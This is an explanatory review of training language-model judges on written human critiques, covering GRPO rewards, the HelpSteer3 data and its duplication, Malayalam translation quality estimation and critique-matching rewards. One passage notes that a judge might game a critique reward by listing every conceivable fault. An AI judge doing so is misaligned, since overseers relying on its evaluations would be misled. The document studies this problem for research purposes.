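# Training Language-Model Judges on Written Human Critiques Instead of Scores Alone

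## Scores, written remarks and how a language model learns to judge

A language-model judge is a language model that evaluates outputs, usually those of other language models. It reads a request and one or more answers, writes an assessment, and then gives a score or chooses between the answers. Developers use judges to compare systems and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a number for each one, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with higher numbers. Researchers also use the terms "generative reward model" and "LLM-as-a-judge".

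A language-model judge is usually trained on people's ratings of answers or their choices between two answers. People can also write down what is wrong with an answer. Since 2025, several research groups have used such comments to train judges, hoping they contain information that ratings and choices leave out. Experiments are needed to show whether they do, and how much.

A good judge matters most when outputs are too long, numerous or difficult for people to evaluate unaided. Methods for supervising AI systems under those conditions are called scalable oversight, and such a judge is one candidate. Human comments are seldom full expert reviews, though. They are a form of weak supervision, in which developers use cheap, incomplete or noisy training signals in place of full expert annotation.

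### What a score leaves out

Some judges rate one output at a time with a single number, called a scalar score, for instance from 0 to 100. Others choose between two answers to the same request. These judges learn from preference labels, which record the answer a person preferred in each pair.

Scoring needs a consistent scale, but one annotator's 70 may be another's 55. Choosing between two answers avoids this problem because the annotator compares them directly, but it gives no information about absolute quality, so the better of two terrible answers still wins. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a preference dataset built for NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave annotators a separate option for pairs in which neither response was valid. A judge's score can also be nearly right, such as 58 where a person gave 60, whereas its choice is either right or wrong, and random guessing is right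 half the time.

Suppose two translations of a medicine leaflet both score 60. One reads smoothly but omits the "not" from "do not take with alcohol". The other gets every warning right, but its grammar is so clumsy that the reader must go over each sentence twice. Translation researchers have annotation schemes for recording such differences, but a model trained only on the two scores can't learn from them that the faults differ, or that one could put somebody in hospital. A preference label would not help much either, since it would show which translation the annotator liked better but not why. Such a label carries at most one bit of information, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries fewer than seven.

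Written comments can supply information that scores leave out. A remark is an annotator's short free-form note identifying an error, such as "negation missing in the alcohol warning". A critique is a longer assessment, written by a person or a model, of what is good or bad in an output and why.

A conventional reward model reads an answer and outputs a single number, r, with no written remarks. It is usually trained on preference labels with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). An answer that scores one point higher therefore has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained both conventional reward models and judges that write remarks on the same data. On RM-Bench, where the wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single word, their best judges reached 84.2 percent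 and their best conventional models 82.4 percent. On JudgeBench, which mixes knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding, the figures were 75.1 and 73.7 percent.

That looks like a small advantage for writing before deciding, but those judges were built from a model already trained in reasoning. When the team instead built a judge from Llama 3.3 70B, the same model as the conventional graders, and trained it on the full dataset, it scored 53.4 percent on JudgeBench, barely better than chance. A conventional grader built from the same model and trained on the same data scored 68.9 percent. So a written assessment seems to help only when the model can reason, and each verdict then takes more than a hundred times as much computing.

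### Rewarding the verdict: outcome reward and GRPO

An outcome reward depends only on whether the judge's final score or choice matches the human one. For a choice it could hardly be simpler:

R = 1 if the judge's choice equals the human label, and R = 0 otherwise.

When a judge predicts scores, its reward can depend on how close it comes to the annotators' scores instead of on an exact match. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had their judge give each of two responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and then rank the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. The reward was minus the sum of the three errors. If the judge gives scores of 4 and 2 where the annotators gave 3 and 2, and ranks the pair 2 where they ranked it 1, the reward is −(1 + 0 + 1) = −2. A perfect answer gets 0, and an answer in the wrong format has 100 subtracted. The reward did not depend on the judge's written analysis, although the annotators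 had explained each preference in writing.

A trainer cannot tell from a reward alone how to change the model. A reward of 1 means little if every attempt at that item earns 1, so the trainer needs a baseline to compare it with. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets this baseline by training a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for training a mathematics model. GRPO doesn't use a second model and instead compares the rewards of several attempts at the same item.

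1. Take one item and sample several complete outputs from the current model. Each sampled output is a rollout. The DeepSeekMath team drew 64 per question, the NVIDIA team 8.
2. Give each rollout its reward.
3. Subtract the group's average reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. Assign that advantage to every token (word or piece of a word) in the rollout.
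5. Adjust the model so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.

Two mechanisms limit how much the last step changes the model. First, the algorithm compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the rollout, and gives no further credit once the ratio has moved past a set margin in the rewarded direction. Second, a penalty grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference copy of itself.

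An item from the NVIDIA data shows what this does to a judge. A user asks a chatbot to change "<=" to "<" in one line of a Python program. Response 1 returns the whole function with the sign changed and thanks the user for pointing out the mistake. Response 2 returns the single corrected line with a sentence on its effect. According to NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the dataset's public description, all three annotators preferred Response 1, and by the same margin. Imagine four rollouts from a judge in training:

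| Rollout | Choice | Reason the judge gives | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Response 1 | The user gets complete code with the change in place | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Response 1 | It thanks the user politely | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Response 2 | It is shorter | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Response 2 | It explains the effect of the change | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward differs from it by 0.5, so the average squared difference is 0.25, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.5. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, gives this formula for the standard deviation. Dividing the differences from the mean, +0.5 and −0.5, by 0.5 gives the advantages +1, +1, −1 and −1.

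Rollouts 1 and 2 get the same credit, so the update makes the tokens about politeness more probable by the same rule as the tokens about completeness. In their comments, though, the annotators stressed the completeness of the code, and none of them praised the thanks. The update also makes both the reason and the verdict in rollout 4 less probable, even though the reason is reasonable.

A reasonable argument for outcome reward is that it discourages bad reasons in the long run, because a judge that favours polite answers will choose wrongly on other items and lose reward. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, accept that outcome reward indirectly shapes a judge's criteria in this way, and they think it works well on tasks where correctness determines the verdict. They see a problem with subjective tasks, where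 much depends on which criterion the judge picks, but the reward doesn't single out the tokens where it picks one.

The defence is also weaker for choices between two answers than for mathematics, because a judge that guesses earns the reward half the time, while a guess at an open numerical answer almost never earns it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that current judges often pick the preferred answer for poor reasons.

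The size of the advantages depends on the group. With three correct rollouts out of four, each correct one gets about +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. With four out of four, no rollout is above average and the judge learns nothing from the item. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to items on which the rollouts nearly all agree, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, points out. One success among eight gets +2.65, while each success in an even split gets +1. Without the division the figures would be 0.875 and 0.5. Some researchers therefore drop it, although the judge then learns less from a rare success on a hard item. Hong and colleagues use one such variant, Dr. GRPO, for the outcome-reward judge they compare with their own. Rollouts 1 and 2 tie in every version, because their rewards are equal before normalising.

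### Where human text can enter

One annotator of the Python item wrote that Response 2 showed a single changed line and left the user to build it into the program. A researcher could use that comment in four different ways.

The simplest way to use a written comment is to put it in the judge's input, next to the two responses. Such a judge needs a person's comment for every new item, even after training, so it can turn comments into scores but cannot replace the person who writes them. NVIDIA's guidelines told annotators to open each comment by stating which response was better and by how much. Unless researchers remove that sentence, the judge can copy the answer from it, and high accuracy would not show that it can judge the responses itself.

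A trainer can instead hide the comment from the judge and use it to mark the judge's own critique, checking whether the critique raises the point about the missing program. This mark is a critique reward, a training reward for the content of the critique, and it can separate rollout 1 from rollout 2. Papers often call it a "process reward", which is confusing because in *DeepSeekMath* process supervision means a reward at the end of each reasoning step, with no human comment involved. The marker is usually another language model, and its mistakes pass into the reward. A critique reward also allows reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. For instance, a judge might list every conceivable fault so that one of them matches.

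The comment can also serve as a hint to a teacher model. In the method of Hong and colleagues, the teacher is a copy of the judge that receives the comment as input. The judge being trained does not receive it, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Nobody labels critiques as good or bad in this method, and the human comment affects training only through the teacher's token probabilities.

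A researcher might also turn the comment into a checklist question, such as "Does the response give the complete corrected program?", and compile questions from many comments into a list of criteria. A judge then applies these criteria to answers no annotator has seen.

These are different experiments, so the results of one do not carry over to another. A judge that does well when it is given a human comment may not have learned to find faults without one. A comment too vague to serve as a marking key might still help guide a teacher. The input method also needs human text every time the judge is used, while the other three need it only in training. Getting enough of that text is difficult. Most preference datasets are label-only, with no human critiques, so any method that needs a comment for each training item can use only a small part of the existing data.

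All four uses concern training a judge, but an earlier line of work used human text to train the model that produces the answers. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) argued that a comparison between two outputs conveys little about what people want. Annotators described the most important shortcoming of a machine-written summary, and a language model wrote five revisions in response. A model then picked the revision that best incorporated the feedback, and the researchers trained the summariser on that revision. With 5,000 such examples, the method did about as well as training on human-written summaries, or better. Combined with a reward model trained on comparisons, it produced summaries that evaluators preferred to the human-written ones about 51 percent of the time.

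The model was unreliable at picking the best revision. Its choice beat a random revision 56 percent of the time, while the longest revision did so 65 percent of the time. Scheurer and colleagues did not train the selector on the human feedback. Recent work on judges adds roughly this training.

### HelpSteer3-Preference, the dataset behind several of the experiments

Much of the recent work relies on one public collection, HelpSteer3-Preference, which has 40,476 samples. Each sample contains a conversation, two responses, a preference on a scale from −3 to 3, and short written reasons from up to three annotators. Of the samples, 18,638 are general, 8,857 cover code, 8,063 are multilingual, and 4,918 cover science and mathematics. The requests come from real conversations with chatbots, and 17 language models generated the responses.

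More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part through the contractors Scale AI and Translated. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed software engineering experience, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the relevant language. They could search the web but could not use language models. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected three to five opinions per sample, kept the three closest to one another, and discarded the sample if those three differed by more than two points.

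The guidelines set a length of one or two sentences, or 10 to 50 words, for each comment. The comments averaged 215 characters, with 247 for code and 144 for the multilingual part. In a keyword count, about half of the comments mentioned correctness, about half coherence, and just under a third length or detail. The true shares are probably higher, because the count relied on a fixed list of frequent words. Some comments identify a fault precisely, while others do little more than restate the label. In one of NVIDIA's own examples, the author writes that Response 1 needs improvement but comes closer to the expected result.

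A companion set, HelpSteer3-Feedback, contains longer critiques, with two to ten sentences on each response. One of its published examples shows how unreliable even careful-looking critiques can be. The user wanted a JavaScript program that reverses the order of the words in a sentence, reverses the letters in each word, inserts the word's first letter between each pair of letters, and handles at most 20 words. One annotator called the code in Response 1 fully correct. Another objected that it inserts the wrong letter. A third wrote that it fails to reverse the words, fails to reverse the letters and does not enforce the 20-word limit. The code does all three, so a judge rewarded for agreeing with the third annotator would learn to report errors that do not exist.

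Agreement on the preferences is high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the team calculated it after dropping the outlying opinions and the disputed samples. It also measures agreement only on the scores, so three people who all chose −2 could have different reasons.

The dataset also contains many duplicates, which matter when interpreting results based on it. After Hong and colleagues removed the multilingual items and the ties, about 35 percent of the remaining rows were byte-identical duplicates. NVIDIA had set aside 5 percent of the data for validation, to test models on items outside their training set, but about 918 of the roughly 1,553 distinct validation rows left after filtering (59 percent) also appeared in the training portion. The same counts appear in the description of *dedup filtered HS3*, a cleaned copy on the model-sharing site Hugging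 Face, which has 19,557 training rows and 635 validation pairs that are not in the training data. According to the description, only 13 groups of identical pairs carry differing labels or comments, so a model could reproduce the verdict and reasons for almost any repeated pair from memory.

The distortion can be large. A judge that memorises all 918 shared pairs and is right on 70 percent of the other 635 would have a measured accuracy of about 88 percent. Real judges will not memorise everything, particularly after a single pass through the data. When two methods train on the same rows, both benefit from the leak, so a difference between them still has some value, but it could reflect which method memorises faster.

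Measures of critique quality suffer most when training and validation share pairs. If the judge is rewarded in training for matching the annotator's comment, then validation on a shared pair compares its critique with the same comment it was trained to match. A closer match may therefore reflect memorization rather than better fault-finding.

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba make some of their comparisons on this validation split. Unless the shared pairs were removed first, those comparisons deserve less weight than results on separate benchmarks such as RM-Bench, which the overlap within HelpSteer3 does not affect.

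## Short error remarks on English–Malayalam translations

The comments in HelpSteer3 explain a choice between two answers. Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, used simpler data, in which each machine translation has a score from 0 to 100 and a remark of a few words on what went wrong. They used a reinforcement-learning method they call ALOPE-RL to train a judge for quality estimation, which means predicting how good a translation is without a correct version to compare it with. The judge's scores tracked human ones more closely than those of CometKiwi, a specialised system trained on more than 940,000 examples.

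Human remarks help set ALOPE-RL's reward, and they also appear in the judge's prompt during both training and testing. Nearly all of the measured gain seems to come from the prompt.

### The translations and the remarks

More than 38 million people speak Malayalam, but researchers have little data for checking translations into it. Sindhujan and colleagues took English sentences from finance, news and legal texts, ran them through the open translation model IndicTrans2, and collected human judgments on 5,000 of the results. They used 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Three annotators scored each translation, and their average score counts as the true score.

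The annotators also wrote remarks. The guidelines asked them to name the faulty words and the type of error: untranslated, addition, mistranslation, fluency error or other. They could phrase the remark however they liked, and leave it out if they found nothing wrong.

In one English sentence, a new tax means that train passengers will pay a bit more "to travel AC and first class" (AC means air-conditioned carriages). The Malayalam translation omits that phrase and keeps only the small rise in ticket prices, so a reader would conclude that every passenger pays more. Two of the three annotators quoted the missing words. The third wrote "Missed some parts", which is true but too vague to help anyone fix the translation.

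*IndicMT Eval* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) had already provided detailed error annotations for 1,400 English–Malayalam translations, so Sindhujan and colleagues' description of their dataset as the first for quality estimation in this language pair needs qualifying. Their dataset is more than three times as large and has plain scores and remarks, but its translations all come from one system rather than seven.

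### Effort and agreement in four kinds of annotation

The cheapest way to annotate a translation is to give it only a score, a method called direct assessment. The most detailed scheme in common use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which an expert marks every faulty stretch of text, assigns each a category from a fixed hierarchy, and grades its severity. A formula then computes the score, commonly by starting from zero and subtracting 5 for each major error and 1 for each minor one, so a translation with two major errors and one minor error gets −11.

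Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a lighter scheme without error categories in *Error Span Annotation* (ESA). Annotators mark errors in the text as minor or major, then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves with their markings in view. In an English–German trial, the typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. Kocmi and colleagues also estimate that an MQM annotation can cost up to about ten times as much as a plain score, partly because trained experts can charge double, but they had no timings for plain scores.

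Writing a remark should take longer than giving a plain score but less time than ESA, since the annotator doesn't have to mark exact boundaries or grade each error. The University of Surrey's press statement, *First-ever dataset to improve English-to-Malayalam machine translation fills critical gap*, describes the remarks as quick notes by professional annotators. But Sindhujan and colleagues give no timings, so the saving over ESA is an assumption. It is reasonable for a remark like "Missed some parts" but less so for one that copies out the faulty words, which may take as long as highlighting them. Marking errors is also getting faster. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had software mark likely errors in advance, and the time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31.

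| Scheme | What the annotator records | Evidence on effort | Agreement on scores (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | A number from 0 to 100 | Perhaps a tenth of the cost of MQM | 0.53 (English–Hebrew) |
| Score and remark | A number and a short free-form note | No timings | 0.95 (English–Malayalam) |
| ESA | Faulty stretches, minor or major, then a number | 34 seconds per segment | 0.48 (English–German) |
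| MQM | Faulty stretches with category and severity | 49 seconds per segment | 0.28 (English–German) |

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no linear relation. The Malayalam figure of 0.952 is very high. Rosenbaum, Siani and Kernerman (2026), in *MTQE.en-he*, had three experts score English–Hebrew translations. They found an average correlation of 0.534 between each expert's scores and the mean of the other two, which they consider reasonable for such scores. Part of the difference may be because about 73 percent of the Hebrew translations scored 70 or more, leaving less variation for the experts to agree about.

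The Malayalam team's review process probably explains more of the agreement. Sindhujan, Kanojia and Orăsan (2025), in *Prompt-based Explainable Quality Estimation for English-Malayalam*, describe weekly meetings in which they checked random samples, passed any discrepancies to all three annotators, and reviewed the updated annotations the following week. These reviews took longer than planned, which added to the time needed to collect the remarks and scores. They are sensible quality control, but they mean that the final scores are not three independent opinions, and annotators working independently would very likely agree less.

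The low figure for MQM deserves some caution too, because Kocmi and colleagues compared their own MQM round with an earlier one that used a different interface and document order. The earlier annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new ones marked 0.53. Still, MQM annotators do not agree well even with themselves. When the same people marked the same texts again two months later, their new markings overlapped with their old ones in only 29 percent of cases.

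Larger comparisons also find weak agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) found in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* that human agreement on both MQM and ESA scores mostly fell below that threshold. One exception was English to Egyptian Arabic, where agreement exceeded 0.90 because about 60 percent of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic and the annotators followed instructions to score these zero.

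Many of these disagreements are omissions. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked experts to revise finished annotations and found that the main benefit was catching errors missed in the first pass. When a reward is built on human error lists, a judge loses reward for reporting an error missing from the list, even though the judge may well be right. Pooling the remarks of three annotators, as Sindhujan and colleagues do, reduces the problem. But as with HelpSteer3, agreement was measured only on the scores, not on the errors named.

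The choice of annotators may matter as much as the annotation scheme. Sai and colleagues first tried crowd workers and got inconsistent results with both plain scores and MQM. They then hired language experts with translation experience. Two of these experts reached a Kendall correlation of 0.61 on Malayalam, the highest of the five Indian languages studied. Kendall correlation measures how often two people order a pair of items the same way.

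### From remark to reward

Remarks like "Missed some parts" are hard to compare with a judge's critique, so Sindhujan and colleagues first had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, expand them. The model received the English sentence, the translation, the three remarks and a few worked examples, and returned a list of error categories and a description of about 100 words. For the train sentence, the expanded version lists one category, "Untranslated", and describes how the omission makes the price rise look general.

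The reward uses these expansions as its reference, not the remarks themselves. Two native speakers reviewed 20 of them and thought DeepSeek-V3's were slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The researchers then trained one judge on each model's expansions. The judge trained on DeepSeek-V3's had a higher Spearman correlation with the true scores (0.543 against 0.526), which compares only the order of the scores, but a much lower Pearson correlation (0.420 against 0.560). The researchers chose DeepSeek-V3 because Spearman was their main measure throughout. All correlations with true scores below are Spearman correlations.

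The judge in training writes its own error categories and description and then gives a score. Six rewards, each between 0 and 1, assess the result:

- **Exact score.** R = 1 − |predicted − true| / 100.
- **Score bin.** The bins are 1–10, 11–30, 31–50, 51–70, 71–90 and 91–100. A prediction in the right bin earns 1. One in another bin earns 0.9 if it is within 5 points of the true score, and otherwise 0.5 if the bins are neighbours. A prediction two bins away is supposed to earn 0.3 if it is within 15 points, but that can never happen, because the bin in between is always 20 points wide. Everything else earns 0.
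- **Category overlap.** R = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|, where P is the set of categories the judge lists and T the set in the reference. This is the Jaccard index: the number of categories in both sets divided by the number in either.
- **Description.** BERTScore F1, which matches the words of two texts by the similarity of their numerical representations in a language model.
- **Length.** A description of 60 to 140 words earns 1. Outside that range, R = max(0, 1 − |L − 100| / 100) for a description of L words, so 40 words earn 0.4.
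- **Format.** 1 if every required field is present and filled in, 0.5 if some are incomplete, 0 otherwise.

The total is a weighted sum. Sindhujan and colleagues compared three sets of rewards, with these weights:

| Reward | All six | Core four | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Score bin | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Category overlap | 0.20 | 0.25 | – |
| Description | 0.20 | – | – |
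| Length | 0.10 | – | – |
| Format | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

They also ran each set with equal weights. They trained with GRPO, using four rollouts per translation and no division by the standard deviation.

Take a translation with a true score of 48 whose only reference category is Untranslated. One rollout predicts 60 and lists Untranslated and Fluency Error, in the correct format. With the core four rewards, it earns:

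- Score bin: 60 and 48 fall in neighbouring bins, so 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.150.
- Exact score: the prediction is 12 points off, so 0.30 × 0.88 = 0.264.
- Category overlap: one category in common out of two, so 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.
- Format: 0.15 × 1 = 0.150.

The first rollout's total reward is 0.689. A second rollout also predicts 60 but lists only Mistranslation, so its overlap is 0 and its total is 0.564. The first rollout's total is higher because the category reward gives it credit for listing the omission.

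The 0.125 difference between them is large for this reward. Each extra point of error lowers the exact-score reward by only 0.003, so a judge's score would have to be about 42 points further off to lose as much that way. Crossing a bin boundary can lower the reward by more than 0.125. For example, a prediction of 32 is further from 48 than a prediction of 60 is, but it earns more from the two score rewards (0.552 versus 0.414) because it falls in the right bin.

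Category overlap also discourages a judge from listing every possible fault. If it lists all four specific error types and only one is right, the overlap is 0.25. However, the reward does not depend on where the error is. A judge that wrongly identified "from July 1" as missing from the translation of the train sentence would still earn full marks for answering Untranslated. In the core set, then, the phrase that two annotators quoted affects the reward only through a one-word label. The description reward could in principle use the phrase, but a description that named the wrong omission might share most of its wording with the reference and still score well.

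### Remarks in the judge's prompt

Sindhujan and colleagues ran several judges with and without the annotators' remarks in the prompt. Gemma-3-4B is a small open model with about four billion parameters. "Fine-tuned" means that the model learned to imitate the true scores and DeepSeek-V3's expansions, without reinforcement learning.

| Judge | No remarks in the prompt | Remarks in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
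| Gemma-3-4B, no extra training | 0.226 | 0.411 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.277 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no extra training | 0.474 | 0.562 |

Adding the remarks raises the small model's result from 0.226 to 0.411 before any training on the dataset. This isn't surprising, because the judge has to predict the average score given by the same people who wrote the remarks. A remark like "Missed some parts" makes a score in the nineties unlikely. Annotators could leave the space blank only when they found no error, so three blank remarks make a low score unlikely.

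The best ALOPE-RL judge, trained from Gemma-3-4B with the core four rewards, reaches 0.571. Its test prompts also contain the remarks, since the researchers used a prompt with a place for all three throughout the main comparison. The figure is therefore for a judge that needs three people to read and comment on each translation first.

On the same test set, CometKiwi scores 0.474 and xCOMET, a related system, scores 0.352. Sindhujan and colleagues describe their result, 0.571, as the new state of the art, but their system gets the remarks, while CometKiwi and xCOMET see only the source sentence and the translation. DeepSeek-V3 is a fairer comparison. It scores 0.562 when it also gets the remarks, which is not significantly different from 0.571.

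After training on 4,000 examples, a small model turned remarks into scores about as well as a far larger one, and significantly better than fine-tuning did (0.525). This could be useful to someone with archived remarks but no scores. It would not help much with new translations, because anyone who can ask an annotator for a remark can also ask for a score. The annotators' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.924 with one another, although the weekly reviews may have inflated it. The judge's predictions were off by 14.7 points on average.

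### Remarks in the reward

Sindhujan and colleagues trained three small models, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with all three reward sets and both weightings. They kept the remarks in the prompt each time, because the prompt has to stay the same to isolate the effect of the reward. Only the core and all-six sets include rewards for the content of the critique.

| Model and weighting | All six | Core four | Score only |
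|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, chosen weights | 0.505 | 0.571 | 0.485 |
| Gemma, equal weights | 0.543 | 0.542 | 0.550 |
| Llama, chosen weights | −0.020 | 0.185 | 0.292 |
| Llama, equal weights | 0.148 | 0.283 | 0.208 |
| Qwen, chosen weights | 0.233 | 0.225 | 0.263 |
| Qwen, equal weights | 0.162 | 0.106 | 0.202 |

Gemma's best core run reached 0.571, compared with 0.550 for its best score-only run. Sindhujan and colleagues take this as evidence that rewarding the right error category adds something beyond the score. However, the core set is ahead by 0.086 with the chosen weights and slightly behind with equal weights. Llama and Qwen both did best with score-only rewards. The core set beats score-only rewards in two of the six rows.

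Gemma's two score-only runs also suggest how much these figures can vary by chance. Both runs give the exact-score and bin rewards equal weight, and only the format reward's share differs between them. Once all four rollouts follow the format, they earn the same format reward, which cancels out when the trainer subtracts the group average. After that, the two runs differ only in the overall size of the reward. Yet they ended at 0.485 and 0.550, a difference about three times the 0.021 credited to the error categories.

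Other features of the experiment support the same conclusion. The researchers report one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs and no significance test for the difference between 0.571 and 0.550. The dataset has no validation split, so they seem to have used results on the test translations to pick the better weighting for each reward set, which favours lucky runs.

Adding the description and length rewards did not help reliably either. Gemma dropped from 0.571 to 0.505 with the chosen weights and stayed level with equal weights, while Llama got worse with both. Sindhujan and colleagues suspect that the similarity measure is too noisy for free-form text. If they are right, their reward was least able to use the description, which is the most informative part of the human remark.

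A critique reward might still improve the critiques without changing the scores, but the evidence for this is limited. The core-trained judge's categories matched DeepSeek-V3's with an F1 of 0.643, a measure that combines the share of listed categories that are correct with the share of correct categories that are listed. The judge was worst at recognising clean translations, and only a quarter of its "No errors" answers matched the reference. The researchers do not report the same figures for a judge trained on scores alone, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.643 came from the reward and how much from the remarks in the prompt.

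### Word tags and judges without human help

The team also tried replacing remarks with a cruder signal, a tag of OK or BAD on each word of the translation. Software can produce these tags by aligning a machine translation with a person's corrected version. Such tags exist for more languages than remarks do, but they still require a person to work through every translation, including those in the test. They are harder to interpret than remarks, especially when a phrase is missing. The software then tags the word to the right of the gap, so in the train sentence a correct Malayalam word would be labelled BAD without any explanation for the judge.

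On Malayalam, the best judge with word tags in its prompt reached 0.331, below the 0.571 reached with remarks, and its average error rose from 14.7 to 18.7 points. Sindhujan and colleagues also tested tags on Tamil, Marathi and Hindi, always with Gemma-3-4B. The first two columns show whichever result was better, the one from the core reward set or the one from the all-six set.

| Language | Tags in the prompt | No human signal in the prompt | Fine-tuned, no signal |
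|---|---|---|---|
| Malayalam | 0.331 | 0.241 | 0.277 |
| Tamil | 0.311 | 0.277 | 0.288 |
| Marathi | 0.249 | 0.269 | 0.247 |
| Hindi | 0.122 | 0.179 | 0.114 |

Tags helped in Malayalam and Tamil and hurt in Marathi and Hindi. The researchers point out that Malayalam and Tamil are Dravidian languages, which put much of their grammar into word endings, where a tag on a single word can locate an error. Marathi and Hindi are Indo-Aryan and rely more on word order. This may explain the difference, but two languages from each family are too few to tell, especially when the training sets range from 1,499 translations for Hindi to 4,000 for Marathi. Even in Malayalam, tags helped only with the core rewards. With all six rewards, the judge scored 0.231 with tags and 0.233 without. Only the Malayalam data has remarks, so the researchers' conclusion that remarks are a more "language-agnostic" signal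 than tags is based on one language.

The Malayalam judge with no human signal in its prompt matters most for supervision, because it has to find the errors alone. It scored 0.241, while untrained Gemma-3-4B scored 0.226. CometKiwi scored about twice as high under the same conditions.

This run still trained on the core rewards, so it needed reference categories. Sindhujan and colleagues do not say where these came from, but they were probably based on word tags. The run belongs to the comparison with word tags, for which DeepSeek-V3 wrote a separate set of explanations from the tags. If the categories did come from tags, the experiment has not tested whether a judge can learn from remarks to find errors without them. If they came from remarks, rewarding the judge for matching them taught it almost nothing it could use without remarks.

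A direct test would be to train some judges on remark-based categories and others on scores alone, with several runs of each and the remarks left out of the prompt. The material should be available, because *Quality Estimation for Machine Translation in Low-Resource Settings* (Sindhujan, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes ALOPE-RL, describes all the datasets, models and code as public.

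## Rewarding a judge for making the same points as a human critic

The Malayalam experiments did not show whether a judge can learn from human remarks to find faults on its own. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba come closer to testing this in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Their method, RM-NLHF ("reward modeling from natural language human feedback"), uses the annotators' comments in HelpSteer3 to train a judge but never shows it those comments. The judge reads a request and two answers, writes a critique and picks an answer. It earns a reward if its pick agrees with the human label, and a bonus if its critique also makes the annotators' main points.

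In the paper's tests, the bonus made a small judge about two percentage points more accurate, a smaller gain than the printed average implies. It also made the judge's critiques more useful for correcting answers.

### Correct choices with flawed critiques

The first reason for the bonus is that a judge can guess the right answer by luck. Wang and colleagues argue that outcome reward then also reinforces whatever reasons the judge wrote, which adds noise and makes training less effective.

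Judges sometimes picked the right answer but wrote a critique that did not match the human one. This happened in 26.10 percent of the correct choices by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62 percent of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.24 percent of those by a judge with seven billion parameters.

A rough calculation shows how much of this could be luck. Suppose a judge either sees the real difference between two answers and chooses correctly, or misses it and guesses at random. Half of its guesses would be wrong, so it would make as many lucky choices as wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro disagrees with the human label on 17.93 percent of the HelpSteer3 test pairs and agrees on 82.07 percent. Under this assumption, it would also choose correctly by luck on 17.93 percent of the pairs, which is about 22 percent of its correct choices. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which agrees with the human label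 on 80.42 percent of the pairs, the share would be about 24 percent.

The measured shares are higher by about 4 and 9 points. Shallow rules that do better than chance, such as preferring the longer answer, could explain the difference. The measure could also be at fault, because it counts a critique as flawed when it differs from what the annotators wrote, even if the critique is correct.

### Counting the points two critiques share

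A language model, OpenAI's small GPT-5 mini, marks the judge's critique against the human one. Its instructions set out these steps:

1. List the decisive points in the human critique, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own. If the human names a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake, count only that error.
2. List the decisive points in the judge's critique.
3. Count the matches. Two points match only if they mean the same thing, concern the same answer, and are both praise or both criticism.
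4. Compute precision (the share of the judge's points that match), recall (the share of the human points that the judge makes), and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the human critique has three points, the judge's has four, and two match. Precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/3. F1 equals twice the number of matches divided by the total number of points in both critiques, which is 4/7, or about 0.571.

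The reward is then:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the choice is wrong
- 1 if the choice is right and F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the choice is right and F1 is above 0.5, where λ is the size of the bonus

The judge in the example gets the bonus. If it had made one more point that the human did not, F1 would have been 4/8, exactly 0.5, and it would have got nothing extra. The threshold is strict when the human critique is short:

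| Points in the human critique | Points matched | Most points the judge can make and still get the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | No bonus possible |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |

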